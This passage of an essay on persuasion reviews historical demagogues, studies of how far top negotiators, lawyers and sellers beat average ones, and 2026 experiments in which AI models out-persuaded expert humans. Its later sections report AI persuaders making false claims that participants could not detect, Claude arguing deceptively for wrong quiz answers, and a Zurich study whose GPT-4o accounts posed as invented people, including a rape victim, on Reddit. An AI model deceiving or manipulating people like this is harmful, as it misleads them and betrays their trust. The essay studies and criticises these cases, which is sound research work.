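This figure is called a persuasion rate. In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an American Economic Association interview, Wang compares it with about 11% for Fox News and 6–20% for news media in most other studies. The uncertainty range for Coughlin's rate is roughly 11% to 46%, so it could be similar to that of Fox News.

The assumption about Roosevelt's vote without Coughlin also looks too high. Roosevelt won 58.4% in the counties studied, so it implies that Coughlin reduced his share there by more than 12 percentage points. At a persuasion rate of 28%, that would require about 62% of voters to have been regular listeners, but Coughlin's audience of 30 million was well under half of American adults. Listeners may have influenced their neighbours, or the effect of a stronger signal may have levelled off. The data on listening are also weak, because they come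 from a 1938 poll that asked people to remember whether they had listened before the 1936 election and recorded their location only by state.

Even so, a real effect is likely. Comparisons of neighbouring counties with different reception gave similar results, with Roosevelt losing 1.5 to 2.1 points. The writer Wallace Stegner praised the "mellow richness" of Coughlin's voice. But the data cannot separate the effect of his voice from that of his message, his authority as a priest or the novelty of radio, because there was no comparison with a less engaging priest reading the same scripts on the same stations. Coughlin had more influence in counties with many Catholics and less in counties where more people could read. Wang points to the Depression, when Coughlin offered a simple explanation to frightened people who wanted one.

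Coughlin founded a party for the 1936 election and predicted 9 million votes for its candidate, William Lemke, who got fewer than 900,000, according to PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022). Roosevelt won in a landslide. Coughlin could apparently turn some listeners against Roosevelt without getting them to vote for Lemke.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio may also have contributed to the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the station RTLM called for the killing of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10% of the total. According to an abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Good Authority's *rhetoric and violence in the rwandan genocide ii*, he compared villages' radio reception with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide. Hills could block the signal, so differences in reception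 probably had little to do with how much villagers hated Tutsis.

According to The Journalist's Resource, up to 69% more people faced prosecution in villages with full coverage by the station, which accounted for almost a third of the violence by militias and other armed groups. Yanagizawa-Drott found that spillovers into neighbouring villages caused more of the militia violence than direct exposure did. People who had heard the station presumably recruited or joined others who had not.

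Gordon Danning disputes the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He objects that signal strength measures whether people could receive a station, not whether they listened, and argues from qualitative evidence about Rwanda that the station's effect was probably smaller. Many households had no radio, but this alone would not create a false effect, since areas with good and bad reception should differ less when few people listen. The problem is more serious if areas with good reception also had something else that made killing easier, such as open terrain where militias could travel quickly. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted perpetrators, found that radio played a limited part and that most killers joined after face-to-face pressure.

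Even if the 10% figure is right, the station may not have changed anyone's mind about Tutsis. When a station close to the government calls for murder, listeners learn that the authorities want it, that nobody will punish it and that their neighbours have heard the same message. Some people who were already willing to kill would need no further argument, and others would be afraid to refuse. These effects come largely from authority and threat, so a mediocre announcer could have produced them.

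### The Depression, violence and the bargain of 1933

The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in May 1928, although Hitler had been free to speak in Bavaria for over a year. During the Depression, registered unemployment rose to about 6 million by early 1932. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (Gary King and colleagues, 2008) found that Germans voted much as people elsewhere do when the economy collapses. Many of the unemployed turned to the Communists. The Nazis did better among groups such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were less likely to be out of work but had become poor in the slump.

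The Depression doesn't explain why those votes went to the Nazis and not to their rivals on the right. The press magnate Alfred Hugenberg led the German National People's Party, which lost votes. The Nazis had a more energetic organisation, and Hitler had probably done a lot to create it. The movement split into quarrelling factions while he was in prison in 1924, and he reunited it after his release. Rallies could also raise money and attract new members, effects that Selb and Munzert's main results do not measure. They did check local membership, which did not grow systematically faster in the areas Hitler visited, though their samples were too small to show a short-lived increase.

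Oratory without such conditions achieved much less in Britain. Oswald Mosley, one of the best speakers in Parliament, founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932, but it never won a parliamentary seat. He is an example of a famous speaker who failed to win over his audience, though his failure is not a clean test of speaking talent, because Britain's slump was milder and its electoral system punishes small parties.

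Nazi violence also affected elections. In 1930 turnout grew by 2.4 points less in the counties Hitler visited, and the Communists seem to have lost most from this. Selb and Munzert take this as support for historians who think Nazi campaigns intimidated opponents into staying at home. Street fighting killed about a hundred people in Prussia in the weeks before the July 1932 election. By March 1933 the Nazis controlled the police, had suspended civil liberties and were arresting Communists, but they still won only 43.9% of the vote.

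By then Hitler was already chancellor, though he had not won the office in an election. The Nazis had lost two million votes between July and November 1932 and were short of money. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted revenge on his successor, talked Hindenburg into appointing Hitler in a cabinet with a conservative majority. Papen and his allies badly misjudged Hitler, thinking they could control him, but they had their own reasons for making a deal, and his share of the vote made him useful to them.

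### Winning over a few key people

Votes may be the wrong measure of Hitler's persuasiveness, since a leader may gain more by persuading one presidential adviser than by persuading a million farmers. If Hitler was most persuasive in private conversation, Selb and Munzert would not have detected it, because they measured how his public speeches affected votes.

There is some evidence that Hitler had a gift for winning people over in person. In February 1926 Goebbels, then an ambitious official on the Nazi party's left wing, was appalled by a speech in which Hitler rejected that faction's programme. Two months later Hitler invited him to Munich, lent him his car, let him address a large meeting and embraced him afterwards. Goebbels's diary shows him completely won over by this attention, and by the end of the year Hitler had put him in charge of the party in Berlin. But Goebbels already admired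 Hitler and wanted to rise in the party, so he was hardly a hostile target, and flattery and the prospect of a job probably helped.

On the evening of 22 January 1933 Hitler spoke alone for about an hour with Oskar von Hindenburg, the president's son, who had opposed him. On the way home Oskar reportedly said that the Nazis would have to be in the government. This may have been the most consequential private conversation of Hitler's career, and nobody recorded it. Historians have suspected that Hitler threatened to expose the family's financial affairs, which would be coercion rather than persuasion.

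Hitler also failed to persuade people in private. In August 1932 he demanded the chancellorship from President Hindenburg in person, and Hindenburg refused and publicly rebuked him. In December Gregor Strasser, who ran the party organisation and had known Hitler for more than a decade, resigned over Hitler's refusal to compromise. Hindenburg gave way five months after his first refusal, but Papen and others he trusted persuaded him. This record is consistent with Hitler being very persuasive in private, but not irresistible.

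### Leaders and organisations

Studies of other leaders have found larger effects when the leaders stayed in a place or had an organisation behind them. Christian Dippel and Stephan Heblich, in *Leadership in Social Movements* (2021), followed the "Forty-Eighters", leaders of the failed German revolution of 1848–49 who went into exile in the United States and campaigned against slavery. Towns where they settled sent two-thirds more volunteers to the Union Army than comparable towns. The exiles worked for years through local newspapers and social clubs. They chose where to live, so the comparison depends on how well Dippel and Heblich allowed for differences between towns.

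Lydia Assouad, in *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (2020), used a method closer to Selb and Munzert's. She tracked Mustafa Kemal Atatürk's visits to Turkish cities and found that, after a visit, more parents gave their children names in the "pure" Turkish he was promoting. Atatürk was already head of state, so his visits had the prestige and resources of his government behind them. Hitler was seeking office when he gave nearly all of his 455 speeches, so they are the better test of what a demagogue's words can do without state power.

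## How far the best negotiators, sellers and fundraisers exceed the average

Hitler won power once, in Germany, so nobody can tell whether he could have done it again elsewhere. Negotiators, salespeople and fundraisers do similar work with hundreds of new people, so it is possible to check whether their success repeats, which is the fifth question.

### Separating skill from luck

The ideal test gives each persuader many people chosen at random. The result of each conversation then has five parts:

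result = average + persuader + target + pairing + chance

The persuader's part is how much better he does than his colleagues with people in general. The target's part is how easy that person is to persuade. Pairing is how well the two suit each other, and chance is everything else, such as the target's mood that day. Statisticians measure the spread of each part by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent causes add up, so statisticians can calculate what share of the total variance comes from the persuaders.

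Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the persuader's effect on the outcome from the target's. Abrams and Yoon (2007) explain in *The Luck of the Draw* that a lawyer who wins most of his cases may be good at his job or may attract clients with strong cases.

Even with random assignment, the top of a ranking is partly luck. Suppose 100 equally good sellers each talk to 400 random customers, and 5% of customers buy. The sellers will average 20 sales, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4 sales from chance alone. The best of 100 usually lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top seller will make about 31 sales despite being no better than the others.

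Now suppose the sellers' true success rates do differ, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, or two sales in 400. The variance in sales is then 4 from skill and 19 from chance. The firm sees only the total, 23, but it can calculate the variance from chance and attribute the rest to skill, which accounts for 4 ÷ 23, or 17%. To estimate each seller's true success rate, the firm keeps only 17% of that seller's distance from the average, which statisticians call shrinking towards the mean.

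| | 400 customers each | 10,000 customers each |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales | 20 | 500 |
| Share of variance from skill | 17% | 84% |
| Top seller's likely total | 32 (60% above average) | 637 (27% above) |
| Best estimate of his true level | 22 (10% above) | 615 (23% above) |

The sellers have the same skills in both columns, but the top seller will lose most of their lead next year if each seller has 400 customers and keep most of it if each has 10,000.

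The usual method of shrinking estimates toward the average assumes that skill follows a bell curve, so it would treat an exceptionally skilled persuader with a short record as a mediocre one who got lucky. Only a longer record could correct the mistake.

### Student negotiators and twins

In 2008 the organisational behaviour researcher Hillary Anger Elfenbein and her colleagues divided nearly 150 business students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member in a different simulation, such as a merger or a car purchase. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores, according to *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. If scores follow a bell curve, a student who is better than nine in ten of the others would get an above-average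 result in nearly nine negotiations out of ten.

That is a large effect, but good negotiators are hard to identify in advance. *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that the students' scores had little to do with specific personality traits, gender or physical attractiveness. Highly intelligent students created more value for both sides combined but claimed slightly less of it for themselves.

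Other work gives abilities and personality more weight. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined earlier studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all predict negotiation outcomes, although researchers had long believed that such differences hardly matter. But a trait can predict outcomes reliably over many studies and still do so too weakly to be of much use in telling who will do better in a particular negotiation. Elfenbein's later review, *Individual differences in negotiation* (2021), still described the results as relatively weak.

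*Sense and sensibility*, a study published after the meta-analysis, tested people in negotiations between an employee and a recruiter. General mental ability had no relation to the outcome. Pairs with a negotiator who was good at recognising emotions got more in total, and the gains went to that negotiator's counterpart. This contrasts with Zvi Mowshowitz's "persuasion monster", which gets part of its power from reading every signal the other person gives. But the negotiators who read emotions well may have wanted to be fair, and an AI with other aims could use the same ability differently.

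The 2008 design could not separate the effect of a pairing from chance. That would require the same two people to negotiate again with no memory of the first negotiation. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, avoided this problem by studying twins. They recruited 124 pairs at an annual twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and had them haggle over fictional used furniture for cash prizes of $1 to $20. While one twin negotiated with a stranger in one tent, the other negotiated with the stranger's twin in another. If the two negotiations had similar results that neither person's other results could explain, the pairing was probably responsible.

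Twins did perform similarly, but the particular pairing explained more of the variation in financial results than individual differences did. "Maybe there is no one best negotiator," Elfenbein said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Twin peeks* (2018). Individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people *felt* about the negotiation as pairings did. The method probably understates both effects, since a twin is an imperfect copy. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* helps to reconcile the two designs. In its groups of four, people behaved in much the same way whomever they faced, but a fixed manner that works on one person can fail with another. A persuader who could change manner to suit each person might therefore beat any negotiator with a single style, although nobody in these experiments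 tried it.

### Mediators and lawyers

Business students and visitors to a twins festival may differ more from one another than professional negotiators do, because nobody has screened them for the job. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied people who negotiate every week. When the bidding on a used car at an American wholesale auction falls short of the seller's secret minimum price, an auction house employee phones the seller and the highest bidder in turn, carrying offers between them until one of them accepts or gives up. The data cover 78,950 such negotiations and 119 mediators, and about 59% of the negotiations ended in a sale.

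A mediator at the 75th percentile was 22% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th. If closing rates followed a bell curve, a mediator at the 90th percentile would be about 20% more likely to close a deal than the median mediator. Larsen and colleagues randomly reshuffled the mediators' names many times and never got so wide a spread, so at least part of the gap is skill, though the 22% also includes some luck. Mediators were not assigned to cars strictly at random, but the main results changed little when the researchers controlled for the car, the buyer, the seller and the auction price.

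The better mediators brought the two sides to agreement sooner, without wearing them down. Their negotiations were, if anything, less likely to continue after a refusal. The mediators also had little effect on the price. They were good at finding deals that both sides would accept, which is a valuable skill but very different from making someone act against his own interests.

Courts provide a cleaner test. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied 180 lawyers in Travis County, Texas, who represented people too poor to hire their own. A rotating alphabetical list assigned the misdemeanour cases, so the lawyers could not pick the easy ones. The chance that a charge was dismissed was 6 percentage points higher with a lawyer at the 90th percentile than with one at the 10th. A lawyer better than nine in ten therefore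 got about 56% of charges dismissed, compared with about 53% for the average lawyer.

Lawyers' skill had larger effects in some cases than the average suggests. A lawyer one standard deviation better raised dismissals by about 4 points for Black defendants and 2 for White ones. Skill mattered most where the law was ambiguous, much as a recruiter's skill matters most with undecided people. Better lawyers had less experience on average and were less likely to have attended a top law school, so reputation would have been a poor way to identify them. *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* also reports substantial differences between lawyers in one public defender's office, though their pay hardly differed within each cohort.

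The type of representation can matter more than the individual lawyer. In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer was randomly assigned a public defender, and the rest got private lawyers appointed by the court. Anderson and Heaton found in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* that public defenders cut the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. The defenders worked on salary, in an office with investigators and colleagues to consult. The gap therefore shows the effect of an organisation, and it is wider than the gap between a good and a bad lawyer in Travis County, though murder trials and misdemeanours are hard to compare.

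### Hostage negotiators

People who cite star negotiators usually mean hostage negotiators such as Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator who wrote the bestseller *Never Split the Difference* (2016). Police trainers often quote success rates of around 95%, counting a siege as a success if nobody died. These rates lack a comparison group, because no one can randomly withhold negotiators from half of all sieges.

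Many of the incidents also involve no hostages, only a man who has shut himself in a house after a family quarrel or is threatening suicide. Armed police surround him, and he gets tired and hungry and runs out of alternatives. A 95% success rate would show great skill if only half of such people would surrender to an officer who merely waited, but none if 95% would. Negotiators may well save many lives by keeping frightened police officers from rushing in, but then they would be persuading the police as much as the man in the house. The rates are also for teams, not individuals, so they don't show how far Voss exceeded an ordinary colleague.

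### Star sellers

Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis challenged the idea that performance at work follows a bell curve in *The Best and the Rest* (2012). They analysed 198 samples with 633,263 people and found that results nearly always followed a power law, in which a few people produce far more than everyone else. The paper is a standard citation for "star performers" in sales, but its samples were of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes.

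James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the way researchers measure performance can create the long tail. For example, a count of papers in leading journals leaves out everyone who never published in one, which removes the low end of the curve. Some people may also have had more time or better opportunities than others. When researchers measured everyone in a job under comparable conditions, the results looked much more like a bell curve.

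Sales figures seldom meet those standards. John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch (1990) estimated that in complex jobs outside sales, the standard deviation of output is about 48% of the average, and they found wider spreads still in sales. At 48%, someone better than nine in ten colleagues produces about 1.6 times the average. But a seller's revenue is a product of several things:

revenue = customers met × share who buy × average order

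Suppose a seller meets 50% more customers than average, sells to a 30% larger share of them and gets orders 50% bigger because he has the richest territory. He brings in 2.9 times the average revenue (1.5 × 1.3 × 1.5), although his success rate is only 1.3 times the average. Together, these three modest advantages make him look exceptionally talented. Good sellers also tend to get the best accounts as a reward, so an early lucky year can raise their revenue in later years.

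In 1972, David Cravens, Robert Woodruff and Joe Stamper compared sales territories at one company and found that factors such as market potential, the number of accounts and workload explained most of the differences in sales. They could not measure how much skill contributed, because they had only about 25 territories and a good seller can improve some of those factors.

Some of the remaining skill is easy to pass on. In a field experiment at a sales call centre, Jason Sandvik and colleagues (2020) had workers ask a randomly chosen partner for advice in short structured meetings. The workers' sales rose by more than 20%, the gain lasted at least 20 weeks, and the gap between strong and weak sellers narrowed. If a colleague can pick up much of a top seller's advantage in a few conversations, an AI that learns from thousands of recorded calls probably can too.

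### Therapists, canvassers and fundraisers

Therapists usually aren't selling anything, but their results also depend on talking to strangers. In *Waiting for Supershrink* (2003), John Okiishi and colleagues followed 1,841 clients of 91 therapists at a university counselling centre. The clients of the best therapists improved at ten times the average rate. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the average rate was close to zero and even a small improvement would be many times larger. The centre also did not assign clients to therapists at random.

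Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel reviewed the literature in 2013 and found that differences between therapists accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The share was about 3% in controlled trials and 7% in ordinary practice, where patients differ more and therapists have more freedom. At 5%, the standard deviation between therapists is about 0.22 (√0.05) of the standard deviation in patients' outcomes. If half of an average therapist's patients recover, about 62% would recover with a therapist better than nine in ten colleagues, which is a worthwhile gain but far from a tenfold one.

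There is little evidence on individual canvassers, mostly because each one talks to too few people. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) ran an experiment in Miami in which 56 canvassers talked with voters about prejudice against transgender people. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months, but only 501 voters took part, about nine for each canvasser, so the study can't show which canvassers were best.

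Door-to-door fundraisers differ in how much they raise, though sometimes for reasons unrelated to what they say. Craig Landry and colleagues (2006) sent collectors to nearly 5,000 households in North Carolina. Among female collectors, a one-standard-deviation increase in physical attractiveness raised gifts by about as much as offering donors a lottery ticket, which increased them by roughly 50%. A text-only AI would not have this advantage, though one with a generated face might.

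Results also depend on hours worked. Adam Grant and colleagues (2007) let some telephone fundraisers at a university spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship the donations had paid for. A month later, these callers were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money than before. Money per minute had risen only about 12% (2.71 ÷ 2.42), so most of the gain came from longer calling time. The experiment was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an AI could get the same benefit by making calls around the clock.

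### The gap under random assignment

Where the evidence allows, the table compares someone better than nine in ten colleagues with the average performer. Several of the ratios depend on the assumption that performance follows a bell curve.

| Field | Top to average | Who got which target | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyers, Texas | 1.06 | Rotating list | Good |
| Used-car mediators | About 1.2 | Largely random | Fairly good; includes some luck |
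| Therapists, many studies | About 1.2 | Mostly the clinic's usual allocation | Mixed |
| Therapists, one counselling centre | 10 (fastest against average) | The clinic's usual allocation | Weak; average near zero |
| Salespeople | More than 1.6 | Managers and sellers choose | Weak; includes territory and hours |
| Business students negotiating | No ratio; 46% of variation | Everyone in a group met everyone | Good, but few meetings each |
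| Canvassers | Unknown | Random | Too few conversations each |
| Hostage negotiators | Unknown | Whatever incident occurs | No comparison group |

The large ratios come from the fields with the weakest study designs. When people are matched almost at random, the gap is usually modest, with a top professional doing perhaps 5% to 20% better than an average one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found small differences between online persuaders arguing about policy, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The business students are the main exception, perhaps because some of them had no talent for bargaining and would not last long as professionals.

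These figures are limited evidence about Hubbard or Hitler, because the best of 180 lawyers is probably less exceptional than the best of 100 million people. If results follow a bell curve, even a one-in-a-million lawyer, 4.75 standard deviations above the average, would get only about 64% of the Texas cases dismissed, compared with the usual 53%. But 180 lawyers are too few to check whether the bell curve holds that far out. The most gifted lawyers may also be missing from the data because they avoid badly paid work for the courts. And a mediator has one phone call with a car dealer, while Applewhite had twenty years with some of his followers, so a small advantage in each conversation could have built up over time.

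This is strong evidence that very persuasive people are not common in ordinary professions, because they would show up in the data. It is much weaker evidence against a rare genius. But anyone who believes such a genius exists should be able to name a persuader who kept winning by a wide margin with people he had not chosen, and none of the famous persuaders has such a record.

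## Experiments that set AI against expert human persuaders

Researchers can test an AI's persuasiveness by randomly assigning strangers to either the AI or a skilled human, which gives the AI a kind of record that the famous persuaders lack. Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran the largest such test, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

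### How the contests worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Software picked each partner at random, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much more favourable to the proposal that persuader's participants ended up than the control group, in percentage points (pp).

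To find strong human opponents, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to persuade strangers, and hired the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy topics that everyone argued about. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by giving information.

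| Human persuaders | Advantages the researchers gave them | Humans' effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | A £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | Three hours' practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
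| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people's opinions by about 12.9 points, roughly 50% more than the elite debaters did. Defence lawyers and car-auction mediators who outperform 90% of their colleagues do only about 5–20% better than average. The comparison is rough, because changing an opinion is different from getting a charge dismissed, but the AI's lead over the strongest humans was clearly bigger than the usual gap between a top professional and an average one.

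Selection cannot explain the AI's lead, because participants were randomly assigned to their partners and those who did not change their views still counted in the averages. About 4–5% of participants in the policy experiments dropped out before giving a final rating, and in two of those experiments dropouts were more common among people with human partners. The AI still led when the researchers made the least favourable assumptions about the people who dropped out.

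The experiments are also relevant to nostalgebraist's question about people who resist. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those paired with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the groups paired with humans. Someone can change sides by moving only a few points, so this doesn't mean that the AI persuaded half of the firm opponents. But the AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable, and it held on all ten topics.

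### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters compete again after two four-hour sessions. In these sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The second time, they wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance (the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5).

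A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. The researchers also tested the AI at about the debaters' speed and message length. Under those limits, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to +1.6.

The researchers argue that speed and length matter because they let the AI include more facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 sets of conversations, with human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. The limits lowered ratings for strong arguments and for having taught the participant something by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood by only about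 half as much.

Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Persuading people with falsehoods they cannot detect is manipulation, so the experiments measured a mixture of persuasion and manipulation.

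The researchers changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The slowed-down AI also kept an advantage in exchanges per conversation, with 6.4 to the coached debaters' 4.7. Judging by their figures, the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation even after coaching, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. The debaters were apparently more persuasive per claim, and the AI made up for it by making more claims.

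The typed format hurts humans most by limiting how much they can say. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so someone talking for most of a 14-minute conversation could deliver nearly as many words as the roughly 1,900 the AI wrote. The canvassers normally work by talking. But a speaker would still have to remember 37 relevant facts, and an AI can also talk.

### Looking for a genius among 275 persuaders

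An average can hide one exceptional person, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately for the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters were counted twice. None exceeded the AI's average, which was 13.9 points in this analysis. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

Debaters had only about 18 conversations each before coaching, so the method shrinks each person's result towards the group average. This could hide an exceptional persuader who had few conversations. When the researchers removed the shrinkage, three of the 318 estimates looked significantly better than the AI's. About 16 would have done so by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, so these three are not evidence of an exceptional persuader.

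The true differences between persuaders in the same group were small, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With that spread, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations better than the average debater to match the AI. If debaters' skill followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a billion would be that good.

But it is uncertain how much persuaders vary in skill. The analysis could not detect any differences between the debaters, so the researchers used the pooled figure for them. The tournament winners varied more, and the estimated chance that a new winner would beat the AI is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. About one in 13 entrants became winners. If these proportions held for the whole population, around one person in 15,000 would match the AI, which would be a few thousand British adults. The data are also compatible with there being no such people, and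 275 persuaders are too few to tell which is right.

The elite debaters, as a group, did only a little better than people who had won an online tournament. Anyone who could beat the AI by a wide margin in a short typed conversation must be very rare, which counts against the idea that a great persuader simply knows what to say. A talent that depends on a voice, a crowd or twenty years of living together would not have shown up in these conversations, so Hitler might have done no better than the canvassers in 14 minutes of typing to a stranger.

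### Asking for money

The fourth experiment used money because changing a rating costs participants nothing. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

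Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant and the AI by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence for the AI. Clark reported a lead of 10.8 pence, from the paper's first version. The share of participants who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

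The result supports the claim that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but participants could give up at most a pound, and that came from a bonus the study provided. Scam compounds, by contrast, persuade people to sell their houses. The canvassers also normally ask for larger gifts, face to face, and typing may have stopped them from using skills they use in the street.

### Ten months later

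In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5–10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remaining effect was small but probably real (the range is 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how they used it.

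The fading of persuasion hardly matters to someone who needs a vote tomorrow or a bank transfer tonight, but someone who wants a follower for life has to persuade them repeatedly, as the Moonies did with their guests. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up or only replace what has faded, and two smaller experiments had different results. Volunteers in the romance-baiting trial came to trust the AI over a week of daily messages, but participants in a quiz experiment trusted an AI less as the experiment went on.

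### Earlier experiments

AI overtook ordinary human persuaders only recently. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2024 test by Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model was roughly as persuasive as humans, and a review of seven studies that found no significant difference between AI and humans.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name, reports the quiz experiment. Participants answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for being right. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant with a cash incentive, tried to talk them into one of the answers, which was wrong for about half of the questions.

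Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's deceptive arguments cut that to 55.1%, and deceptive humans cut it to 62.4%.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After participants had confidently seen through one of its deceptions, the share of its later suggestions they accepted fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through a human persuader's deception made no significant difference. The decline in Claude's lead is encouraging, but it depended on participants knowing some of the answers, and a victim looking at invented profits on a fake trading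 platform has no such check. The paper's other model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as humans overall, though it was better at deceiving people. That comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment with Claude.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 AI models with one another, using 707 political issues and 76,977 people. Extra persuasion training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Telling the models to pack in facts worked well, so the 2026 experiments used instructions to give information. Tailoring the arguments to the individual did little. That fits poorly with Mowshowitz's "persuasion monster", which gets much of its power from reading the person in front of it.

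In the most notorious experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the AI accounts, which ran on GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. Contractors whom OpenAI had paid to rate the same model's arguments put it at about the 78th percentile of human writers.

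Some of the accounts posed as people with invented histories, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and some were discussing painful subjects with what they thought was a fellow sufferer. The researchers argued that the question was important and that asking permission would have ruined the test, but they abandoned the study after a backlash. Their defence is weak, because the importance of a question doesn't entitle researchers to deceive people about rape, and others have studied AI persuasion with volunteers.

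Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since criminals will not ask for consent either. This is a fair point about the lies, because ethics committees rarely allow them in a laboratory. But the forum's users go there to have their minds changed, so they are not a representative audience. Most of the people the AI outperformed were also amateurs who comment for fun, with no prize to win.

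### Negotiation

AI has done much less well at bargaining than at arguing. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, AI models and "Bayesian" agents, which are programs that calculate the best offer from their estimates about the other players. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on research methods, groups of humans and groups of AI models earned about the same in total, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were rejected more often. A negotiator whose offers nearly always succeed may be asking for too little.

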